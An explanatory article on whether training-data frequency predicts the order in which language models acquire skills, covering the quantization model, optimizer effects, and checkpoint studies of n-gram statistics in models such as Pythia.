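# Does training-data frequency predict the order in which language models learn?

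## What it means for frequency to predict the order of learning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues by training on a large body of text (the corpus). Models learn to copy a word from the prompt early in training and to do multistep arithmetic late, and some abilities appear only in larger models. One of the simplest explanations for this order is the frequency hypothesis, which holds that the more often a skill or piece of knowledge helps to predict the training text, the sooner a model acquires it. The reasoning is older than language models. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of how children learn Spanish words, applies it to children, who have more chances to build up a representation of a word when they hear it often.

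Before anyone can test the hypothesis, "often" and "sooner" both need pinning down, and each has more than one meaning.

### How training works

Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, that token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 means a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 means 10 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over many tokens. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss. A model's size is its number of parameters.

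Researchers track learning through checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) saved 222 checkpoints in each of five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model and prompted them with "This is". At step 0, the model continued with random tokens. At step 100, after 3.3 million tokens of text, it produced a row of commas, and 99.8% of the output across all prompts was "the", commas and periods. By step 1,000, it repeated phrases like "of the first". By step 10,000, it wrote "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

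Each run used a different random shuffle of the corpus, so the order of learning must come from the statistics of the text and the way the network learns, rather than from the order of the training examples.

### Three meanings of frequency

The simplest measure of frequency is unigram frequency, which is how often a word occurs regardless of context. Word counts roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank, so a few words are very common and most are rare. In the standard case, frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the thousandth word is a thousand times rarer than the first. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the corpus behind OLMo-2, a family of models with open training data. "China" occurs 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times,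 a ratio of about 65, though both names are familiar. A threefold difference in difficulty can easily change which of two behaviors is learned first if their frequencies are similar, but it will hardly matter if their frequencies differ a thousandfold. Frequency should therefore look like a better predictor over a whole vocabulary than among words with similar counts.

The second meaning is frequency in a given context. "Francisco" is uncommon overall but very likely after "San". An n-gram model captures this by predicting each word from the previous n−1 words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) treat overall frequency and frequency in context as separate predictors of a language model's behavior. They compute probabilities for sequences of one to five words from the model's training corpus.

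The third is use frequency, the share of training tokens on which a skill or piece of knowledge improves the prediction. The idea comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The next section covers the paper's theory that learning is the accumulation of discrete skills. Its example of a useful skill is arithmetic, because a model can continue the text "2534 + 7261 =" much better by adding than by remembering.

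One question from Chan and colleagues pulls the three apart: which country is larger, France or Brazil?

- By unigram frequency the answer would be France, with 211.5 million mentions against 67.3 million. Brazil is about fifteen times larger.
- Frequency in context would mean counting how often each name follows the exact words of the question. Ordinary text probably contains few such cases, or none.
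- The use frequency that matters here belongs to the skill of recalling two areas and comparing them. It depends on how often text calls for that comparison, and the fame of France has little to do with it.

The researchers could change these quantities independently. When they mixed more worked comparisons into the training text, the model became more likely to ever learn to compare, but its early tendency to name the country mentioned more often stayed the same.

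The hypothesis is about use frequency, which is the hardest kind of frequency to count. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) note that one task can take many surface forms. For example, a search for digits around a plus sign misses sums written in words. They avoided this problem by injecting artificial tasks into the corpus at known rates. Studies of natural text mostly use word or n-gram counts instead, so a weak result may be due more to a poor measure of use frequency than to a flaw in the hypothesis.

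### Two meanings of order

"Sooner" can mean earlier in a single training run. It can also mean at a smaller model size, when researchers train a series of increasingly large models and note which new behaviors appear at each size.

There are reasons to expect the order of learning over training steps to match the order over model sizes. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) hypothesized that size and training time affect what a model has learned but not the order in which it learns. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that models of different sizes make similar predictions once they reach the same perplexity (a rescaled form of the loss). All of them went through a stage of favoring text that was grammatical but had little to do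 with the real world, and only the large ones got past it. If small models follow the same path as large ones but stop earlier, the two orders are the same.

The order in which a model learns things during training can differ from the order in which they appear as model size increases, because training time limits how many examples a model has trained on, while size limits how much it can store. Suppose that a rare fact takes up very little capacity and a common skill takes up a lot. A large model trains on examples of the skill constantly, so it learns the skill before the fact. A small model, trained for long enough, may learn the fact but never have room for the skill, so the fact would appear first as size increases.

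Huang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a small model may lack an ability that a large one has. It may be undertrained, in which case more data would close the gap, or it may be too small, in which case even unlimited data would not. In their experiments, small models used their neurons for tasks that were common or simple. Updates from the common tasks erased what the models had learned from one example of a rare task before the next example of it arrived.

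A comparison across model sizes often can't tell these cases apart. For instance, in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens. If only the largest models predict some token well, the smaller ones may have lacked the capacity to learn it, or they may have needed more training data.

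### When a behavior counts as learned

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy or surprisal on some behavior against training steps. A researcher needs a rule to get an acquisition time from the curve, and three are in common use.

The first is a fixed threshold: the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes, say, 50%. The second is a fraction of the model's own best score on that behavior. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tried both on a large set of small tasks. The two can disagree completely. Imagine that task A climbs to 90% accuracy, passing 45% at step 6,000 and 50% at step 7,000, while task B never gets beyond 30% and passes 15% at step 3,000. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the model learns A at step 7,000 and never learns B. With a threshold of half the best score, it learns B at step 3,000 and A at step 6,000. (The choice matters for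 real models too, as the section on grammar and task skills describes.)

The third rule fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, and takes its midpoint. Wang and colleagues model the loss ℓ on a single token in its context, at training step a, as

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here ℓ_post is the level at which the loss settles, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and τ is its midpoint, which serves as the acquisition time. Like the second rule, this rule measures when the improvement happened but does not measure how good the result was.

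Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, use a similar measure for whole words. They average a word's surprisal over its occurrences, fit a sigmoid to the averages across training, and find the step where the curve crosses halfway between random-chance surprisal and the lowest surprisal the model ever reaches on that word. This builds part of the link between frequency and acquisition time into the measurement, because a model can reach the cutoff for a common word by learning only how common it is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Suppose a word makes up one token in 500 and its lowest surprisal is 4 bits, so the cutoff is 9.8 bits. A model that has learned only the word's frequency already gives it a surprisal of log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, which counts as acquiring it. For a word that makes up one token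 in 100,000, frequency alone gives a surprisal of about 16.6 bits, which is worse than chance.

*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that a word's surprisal curve tends to flatten for a while near the word's unigram surprisal before it falls further. This makes a single sigmoid unreliable, and a double sigmoid, which has two drops, fits the curves better.

Any rule for deciding when a model has learned something has two practical limits. Acquisition times cannot be more precise than the gaps between checkpoints. Liu, Sun and colleagues used checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so any two tasks that a model learned within one gap are tied. Models also forget. Chang and colleagues found tokens whose surprisal fell and later rose again, so a token's surprisal may cross a threshold more than once.

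### A worked example

Suppose a model learns five behaviors at the steps in the third column. The last column gives the steps for a second hypothetical model.

| Behavior | Occurrences per million tokens | Learned at step | Frequency rank | Learning rank | Second model: learned at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 4,000 | 2 | 3 | 1,200 |
| C | 200 | 2,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,100 |
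| D | 100 | 8,000 | 4 | 4 | 1,300 |
| E | 50 | 16,000 | 5 | 5 | 1,400 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here n is 5 and only B and C have changed places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Correlating raw frequency with raw acquisition time gives −0.9 for the same data, because more frequent items have lower step numbers. Even with so few items, agreement this close would be unusual by chance, since only five of the 120 possible orders give a ρ of 0.9 or more.

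Frequency predicts the order well but the times badly. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the first model would have learned B at step 2,000 and C at step 5,000, based on when it learned A. It took twice that long to learn B and less than half that long to learn C. The second model has identical ranks and the same ρ of 0.9, yet it takes only 1.4 times as long to learn E as A, even though E is twenty times rarer. The first model takes 16 times as long.

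Gaps like this occur in practice. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network learned the rarer task second, as expected, but took only about twice as long to learn it.

Many studies instead report explained variance, or R², which is the share of the variation in acquisition times that a fitted formula accounts for. For the first model, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of frequency and time gives an R² of about 0.77. Fitting the line to the raw numbers for the same five behaviors lowers it to about 0.46. The logarithmic fit for the second model gives 0.76, nearly the same as for the first, even though the two models' acquisition times are very different. The models differ in the slope of the line, which neither ρ nor R² measures.

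Neither number establishes causation. In Chang and Bergen's word list, frequent words tended to be shorter (a correlation of −0.49) and less concrete (−0.64). A regression on frequency alone would attribute any effects of those properties to frequency.

### Difficulty, prerequisites and redundancy

Three other properties of a behavior can produce a link with frequency where frequency does no work, or hide a link that is real.

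Difficulty is how much training a behavior needs at a fixed frequency. If each step in the example covers a million tokens, B appeared two million times in the first model's training before the model learned it, and C only 400,000 times. B therefore looks harder, and its difficulty cancelled its advantage in frequency. Difficulty can also strengthen the relationship between frequency and learning order. Any particular ten-word sequence is at most as common as the two-word sequences inside it, so patterns that depend on long contexts tend to be individually rare as well as hard. Wang and colleagues found that models learn both rare tokens and tokens that need long contexts later. It is hard to tell from a correlation on natural text which of the two properties causes the delay.

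A prerequisite is a behavior that a model must learn before another, or that makes the other quicker to learn. One of the tasks from Liu, Sun and colleagues turns "run" into "RUNNING", which combines forming the "-ing" form with capitalizing. Capitalizing is useful wherever the combination is useful, and elsewhere too, so its use frequency is at least as high. Frequency would therefore predict that capitalizing is learned first, even if the real reason were that the combination is impossible without it. When a common behavior has to wait for a rare prerequisite, that dependency hides the link between frequency and the order of learning.

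Redundancy is repeated evidence for the same thing in the corpus, whether as exact copies, paraphrases or related patterns. It can make a count understate or overstate how much evidence a model gets. A count of one phrasing misses the paraphrases, so a fact can look rare and still be learned early. Chan and colleagues had to add up "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." to get a fair total for a single country. Five hundred copies of one web page may teach a model less than five hundred independent sentences would, in which case the count overstates the evidence. People also tend to write in many different ways about the subjects they write about often, so a raw count may predict acquisition well partly because it tracks variety.

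## Theory: why frequent patterns should be learned first

Michaud and colleagues developed the most explicit theory behind the frequency hypothesis to explain why language models' loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size or training time, while particular abilities often appear abruptly. They proposed that a model learns a very large number of separate things, each of them suddenly and the most used ones first. The loss averages over so many small jumps that it looks smooth.

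### The quantization model

The theory, which they call the quantization model, rests on three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others. This gives them a natural order, and an optimally trained network learns them in that order. A larger network, or one that trains for longer, gets further down the same list.
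3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

Let p_k be the use frequency of the k-th most used quantum. The third hypothesis is that p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), where the positive number α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. If α is 0.4, a network uses the tenth quantum about 25 times (10^1.4) less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often.

To get from frequencies to loss, assume that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on that prediction from b to a. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

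L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network lacks, and it shrinks roughly as n^−α. Michaud and colleagues analyze three factors that could limit n.

Suppose first that capacity limits how many quanta a network can learn. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C of them.

Suppose data is the limit, and a network can learn a quantum only if its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. In a set of D examples, about D·p_k use quantum k. The last quantum the network can learn, n, therefore satisfies D·p_n = τ, which gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

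If training time is the limit and the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, a network that learns the first quantum in T steps needs T·k^(α+1) steps to learn the k-th. With α = 0.4 and T = 1,000, it learns the tenth quantum at about step 25,000 and the hundredth at about step 630,000. Learning twice as many quanta takes 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as many steps.

The arguments from data and training time support the frequency hypothesis better than the capacity argument does. In those two arguments, rarer quanta are learned later because they take longer to reach the required amount of training. The capacity argument shows only how many quanta fit in a network. The claim that these are the most frequent quanta depends on the second hypothesis, which is about optimal training, and a real training run may not fill a small network with the best possible selection.

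### One example or many

An older theory has no threshold at all. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzed a learner that simply stores every item it sees together with its label. It answers correctly if the item has come up before and fails if the item is new, so one example is always enough. If item i makes up a share θ_i of the data, the expected error after n examples is

E_n = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n,

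which is the chance that the next item is i, times the chance that i has not come up yet, added over all items. An item that makes up one example in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of being new after 1,000 examples. When the items follow the same power law as the quanta, the error falls as n^−α/(α+1). Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for data, since requiring τ examples instead of one only changes how much data corresponds to a given point on the curve.

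The two theories differ in how closely the order of learning follows frequency. If one item is twice as common as another and a single example is enough to learn either, the rarer item is learned first a third of the time. If learning takes ten examples of each, the rarer item comes first only about 6% of the time, and with a threshold of 100 examples it almost never does. For a threshold of τ examples, the random variation in how long an item takes to reach it is about 1/√τ of the average time, so a high threshold reduces the variation, as Michaud and colleagues note. This variation also makes Hutter's learning curves noisy. Hutter found that single runs get noisier relative to the remaining error as the data grows, so a smooth curve requires averaging many runs.

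Even a high threshold leaves the learning order uncertain when two items have nearly equal frequencies. If one item is only 10% more common than the other, the rarer one still reaches 100 examples first about a quarter of the time.

A high threshold is plausible for anything a network has to work out rather than memorize. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by layers of hidden rules, somewhat like a grammar. With v symbols, m equally common rules per symbol and L layers, a network learns the rules after about v·m^L examples. For 10 symbols with 4 rules each, that is about 160 examples for two layers and 640 for three. The threshold therefore depends on the structure of what is being learned, which is a problem for any theory that uses a single τ.

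### A test with artificial skills

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on multitask sparse parity, a task in which they could set the frequency of every skill. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, exactly one of which is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are on and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn the three positions from examples. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third bit leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each subtask behaves much like an indivisible quantum.

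The subtasks are equally hard by construction and differ only in frequency. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the data and the rarest about one example in 17,000. A batch of 20,000 examples therefore contains roughly 6,900 of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer and separately varied the number of training steps, the amount of data and the width. The networks had between 10 and 500 hidden neurons, and the fixed training sets contained between 10,000 and 5 million examples. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. As steps, data or width increased, the drops came roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the average loss fell as a power law.

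The order was noisier for width than for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting parameters influence which subtasks it learns. This would be expected if capacity limits how many quanta a network learns but doesn't fully determine which ones. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because all the data experiments used the same network size and random seed, which removed one source of noise.

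The theory predicted the order of learning better than the learning times. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned when its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time was proportional to p_k^−0.81, not the predicted p_k^−1. The tenth subtask therefore took about 14 times as long as the first, not 25 times as the theory predicts. The average loss also fell faster than predicted, with a measured exponent for training steps of about 0.45 instead of α/(α+1), or about 0.29. Replacing the theoretical exponent of 1 with 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the theory assumes infinitely many, increasingly rare quanta, while this task has only 500, which makes the loss fall faster toward the end.

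The results for data and width also differed from the predictions. When frequencies fell slowly with rank, the loss dropped much faster with training-set size than predicted. Michaud and colleagues think this happened because they stopped each run when its average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew with data roughly as predicted. For width, the exponent was below the predicted value, α, when α was small and above it when α was large, possibly because size affects how well a network trains as well as how much it can hold.

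In language models, the measured exponent for training steps was instead lower than the theory predicts. The team measured the loss of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from the research group EleutherAI, and found an exponent of 0.083 for model size. By the theory's formula, the exponent for training steps should then be 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077, but it was between 0.037 and 0.06. Such comparisons provide little evidence about the order of learning in any case, since many theories produce power laws. More direct evidence would require a list of the quanta in a language model. The team tried to make one by clustering the model's gradients, as described in the section on grammar and task skills.

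### When frequency alone fixes the order

The sparse parity experiment shows that a network can learn in order of frequency when everything else is equal. The quantization model assumes that this condition holds, at least approximately, in language.

The theory assumes that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount each time the network uses it, but it doesn't need this assumption. Michaud and colleagues also consider a network that, before it learns a quantum, guesses the token from its overall frequency, so the token's surprisal is −log p_k. Learning a rare quantum then helps more per use than learning a common one. A quantum with a use frequency of 1/8 saves 3 bits each time, and one with a frequency of 1/1,024 saves 10 bits. The common quantum is 128 times as frequent but only about 38 times as valuable overall, which narrows the gap without changing the order.

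The assumption that every quantum needs the same number of examples is much stronger. If quantum k has frequency p_k and needs τ_k examples, the time to learn it is proportional to τ_k/p_k, so a large enough difference in τ_k can reverse the order that frequency predicts. Limited capacity can reverse it too, as in the earlier example of a common skill that a small model never has room for. Michaud conceded in a January 2026 essay that common but hard-to-learn mechanisms may appear only at large scale.

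As with word counts, differences in difficulty matter most between quanta of similar frequency. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum is about 630 times more common than the thousandth but only about 14% more common than the eleventh, so small differences in difficulty can change the order of neighboring quanta without changing the broad sequence.

The last assumption is that quanta are independent, so the value of one does not depend on which others the network has. Michaud and colleagues saw signs against this in Pythia. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than at one, which suggests that several quanta contribute to a single prediction. They suggest that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others, and later models of learning include such dependencies. Learning one skill can also make another useless. Memorizing "12 + 7 = 19", for example, helps a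 network only until it learns to add. A quantum's use frequency therefore changes as the network learns, even if the corpus stays the same.

Michaud and colleagues think another assumption, that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, is probably their riskiest. If learning is gradual, frequency can still affect its speed, but a model doesn't gain a skill at any single moment.

### The optimizer changes the effect of frequency

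The claim that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k depends on how the network updates its parameters. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a pattern that matters on 1% of tokens contributes to the gradient with a weight of 1%.

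*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy problem that makes the consequence easy to calculate. Each word has its own parameter, whose distance from the correct value is the word's error, and each word's loss is weighted by its frequency π_k. With step size η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error for word k by (1 − ηπ_k). A larger η would speed up learning of the rare words, but above about 1/π_1, where π_1 is the frequency of the most common word, training becomes unstable on that word. At that limit, the most common word is learned in one step, while a word 1,000 times rarer needs about 700 steps to halve its error and a word 10,000 times rarer needs about 7,000. The number of steps is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the word's frequency, which is the 1/p_k rule.

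Language models usually train with a different optimizer, Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter whose gradients are always 1,000 times smaller than another's still moves about as far per step. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Under sign descent, π_k cancels out in the toy problem and all words improve at the same pace.

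Kunstner and colleagues found a similar contrast in a real language model. They trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent hardly changed the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group.

To check that frequency was the cause, they created the same imbalance in images. They started with MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made the new images by stamping barcodes on copies of existing ones. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam progressed on both. The gap persisted when each step used the whole dataset, so the absence of rare classes from small batches does not explain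 it. However, gradient descent can fit every class quickly despite the imbalance if the inputs have almost nothing in common with one another.

The researchers also proved a version of the result for a simplified classifier in which every class has a single distinct input. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls as 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the frequency of the class and t is training time, so a class ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach a given loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. The researchers acknowledge that the setup favors sign descent, since each input lines up with its own set of parameters.

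Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, extended the analysis to predicting the next token from the current one. Their model is a table with one row for each current token and one column for each possible next token, and training should bring each entry to the probability that the column's token follows the row's token. Under gradient descent, the speed at which a row improves depends only on how often its token occurs, so the model learns the rows almost exactly in order of frequency. If token frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, then after t steps the model has learned the rows of tokens with ranks much smaller than t and has barely started on those with ranks much larger than t.

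Gradient descent also slows down badly. For a large vocabulary of d tokens, it takes about ½·d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value. With 32,000 tokens, halving the excess takes about 90 steps and cutting it to a tenth takes about 5,700. The number of steps sign descent needs grows only with √d, and Kunstner and Bach estimate that it needs a hundredth as many steps for common vocabulary sizes. Experiments on web text with a 32,000-token vocabulary came close to the predictions for both methods. Sign descent has this advantage only when the distribution includes many rare words. If frequencies fell as 1/rank², gradient descent would not slow down as the vocabulary grew, but sign descent still would.

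Sign descent also removes the effect of the context's unigram frequency in this model, leaving only frequency in context. Each entry moves toward its target by the same amount per step, so the time it takes depends on how far it has to go. That distance is the probability of the next token given the current one, regardless of how common the current token is.

Even if Adam behaved exactly like sign descent, it could still learn common patterns before rare ones if those patterns shared parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu et al.) compared optimizers on four losses with weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each loss depended on its own parameter, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace. When each loss depended on all four parameters, sign descent reduced them one after another, from the largest weight to the smallest. A shared parameter can move in only one direction at a time,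 and the most heavily weighted loss determines nearly every sign because it has the largest gradient. The other losses make no progress until that one is almost gone. Skills in a language model probably share many parameters, which makes the sequential case more relevant.

In this case a network learns in order of frequency, but the size of the frequency differences no longer affects the waiting times. With two tasks, the rarer one took at most about twice as long as the common one under sign descent, however rare it was. Under gradient descent the ratio of learning times grew in proportion to the difference in frequency, and Adam was in between. This explains why, in the earlier result, a task ten times rarer took only twice as long. Liu and colleagues call the extreme case the Domino model, in which each skill takes the same time once its turn comes, so the time to learn skill n is proportional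 to n. The table compares the three rules for α = 0.4.

| Frequency rank | Times rarer than the first | Learning time if proportional to 1/p_k | Learning time by the sparse parity fit, p_k^−0.81 | Learning time in the Domino model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| 100 | 630 | 630 | 185 | 100 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,150 | 500 |

Michaud and colleagues had used Adam, and their fit falls between the predictions of the quantization and Domino models. When Liu and colleagues repeated the sparse parity experiment with four settings of Adam, the rate at which the loss fell depended on the settings, and for the best-performing ones it also tended to lie between the two predictions. The Domino model has the odd implication that halving a skill's frequency in an experiment would not delay the learning of that skill unless the change moved it below another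 skill in the ranking.

No optimizer removes the effect of frequency completely. Kunstner and Bach analyzed training in which every step uses the whole corpus, so even the rarest token always contributes a small gradient. But a language model trains on a different small sample of text at each step, and a pattern missing from that sample produces no gradient for Adam to enlarge. A model cannot learn a fact that occurs once in a billion tokens before its first occurrence, as in Hutter's theory, or a skill that needs hundreds of examples before it has trained on that many.

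## Checkpoint studies of n-gram statistics

Researchers chose the frequency of every skill in the sparse parity task, but nobody has a list of the skills that natural text requires. Researchers with the training corpus can instead count its n-grams and measure how closely a model's predictions match those statistics at each checkpoint. Several groups have done this and found that a model's predictions first resemble unigram frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities of longer n-grams. Short contexts are at least as common as the longer ones that contain them, and they are probably easier to use, so either property could produce this sequence.

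### Early tests with artificial text

The idea that networks learn simple statistics first came from outside language research. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed a "distributional simplicity bias", in which a network first relies on the simplest statistics of its data and uses more complex ones as training continues. For images, the simplest statistic is the average value of each pixel, and the next is how pairs of pixels vary together. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent statistics for text.

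They tested the idea on Pythia with text that contained only low-order statistics. They built n-gram models from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and used them to generate sequences of about 2,000 tokens. In unigram text, every token appears at its usual frequency but in random order. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. On average, no predictor can achieve a loss below 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text or 2.04 on the bigram text, and a model approaches those limits only if its predictions match the n-gram probabilities. A model should do worse once it begins to predict the tokens that would come next in real sentences.

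Pythia's loss reached its minimum earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. Both minimums came between about steps 64 and 256, and both losses then rose until about step 1,000. The random seed made little difference.

After that the losses fell again, which the simplicity bias alone would not predict. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to infer an unfamiliar text's statistics from its first part. As this explanation requires, the largest model's loss fell from the beginning of each sequence to the end at late checkpoints but stayed level at early ones. The evidence is weaker for longer n-grams. The loss on 3-gram text flattened for a while but never rose, and the loss on 4-gram text showed no such pattern.

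Long n-grams are hard to count because most of them are very rare. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) avoided counting by limiting how many words can interact. For example, in "The film was not bad, so I ___ it", "not" and "bad" each point towards "hated" on their own, but together they point towards "liked". This is an interaction of order three, between two context words and the missing word. The words don't need to be adjacent, so the order of an interaction is different from the length of an n-gram.

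The researchers designed a simplified network with n layers that captures interactions only up to order 2^(n−1) + 1, which is 3, 9 and 33 for two, four and six layers. They trained a network of each size on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and used it to rewrite 620 stories word by word. They call the results clones. The order-3 clone contains passages like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

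They then trained an ordinary network on the original stories and tested it on the clones. This network was similar to BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss was the same on every clone until about step 6,000. On the order-3 clone it hardly changed after step 10,000, and on the order-9 clone it leveled off at about step 30,000. On the order-33 clone it was still falling when training ended at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, showed the same pattern, and its loss on the low-order clones leveled off within 500 steps.

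Rende and colleagues warn that their sampling method may leave traces of the original stories in the clones. Such traces are unlikely to have caused the differences, because they would make the clones more alike.

### The same sequence in three architectures

Michaelov and colleagues measured the sequence directly in 1,418 model instances, each a single model at a single checkpoint. They used the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and GPT-2 models trained on another corpus, OpenWebText. They also trained 18 small models on OpenWebText, six for each of three architectures. These were Pythia's transformer, which has direct access to every earlier token, and Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a running summary of the text. For each random seed, all three architectures trained on the same text in the same order.

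The test material was about 78,000 words in sentences from the web that did not appear in the training corpora. For each word, the researchers compared the model's log-probability with those from n-gram models with n from 1 to 5. When a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, their method drops its first word and uses the remaining four with a penalty, repeating this step if the shorter sequence is also missing. The "5-gram" probability of an unusual phrase may therefore come from a much shorter n-gram.

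In every model, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. Chang, Tu and Bergen had found the same order in their five training runs, and Chang and Bergen had earlier described an initial stage in which models predict words by overall frequency. The newer study also found that the correlation with shorter n-grams falls as the correlation with longer ones rises, so the models move away from the simpler statistics rather than just adding to them.

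Smaller models end up correlating with longer n-grams almost as well as larger models do, but they stay closer to unigram and bigram probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity for more complex relations between words.

Architecture made very little difference. From step 80 onward, the predictions of the researchers' own transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. The order of learning therefore does not depend on the transformer's attention mechanism.

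The timing is harder to explain. Larger Pythia models went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through it later than the smaller. The models trained on OpenWebText processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, compared with Pythia's 2 million, but generally needed fewer steps, so they generally reached the same stage after less than a quarter as many tokens. If a model needed a fixed number of examples of each pattern, as in the quantization model's argument from data, the number of tokens should predict the timing better than it does. But the corpora and training settings also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count.

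### What the 98% refers to

Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities: a word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They measured similarity by comparing standard numerical representations of word meanings, and they combined the three quantities in a linear regression at each checkpoint.

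The regression went through three phases:

1. The weight on unigram probability rises from near zero to a peak, and the weight on similarity rises with it. The weight on 5-gram probability dips slightly below zero.
2. The unigram weight falls and the 5-gram weight climbs steeply.
3. All the weights settle down.

The fit is best at the unigram peak, where R² is between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. At that point a model has learned little except which words are common, so a formula that includes word frequency can reproduce almost everything it does. The fit then gets worse as the model learns to use context. R² stays above 0.5 from then on, even for the largest models, but their more advanced abilities would be in the part the formula misses. Late in training, the fit is worst for the largest Pythia models, which by then also do better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

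The results hardly changed when the researchers used n-gram counts from the Pile to predict the behavior of models trained on OpenWebText, or the reverse. This makes the finding robust, but it also means that the regression mostly captures general statistics of English, so it can't show that the counts in a particular model's training data caused that model's behavior.

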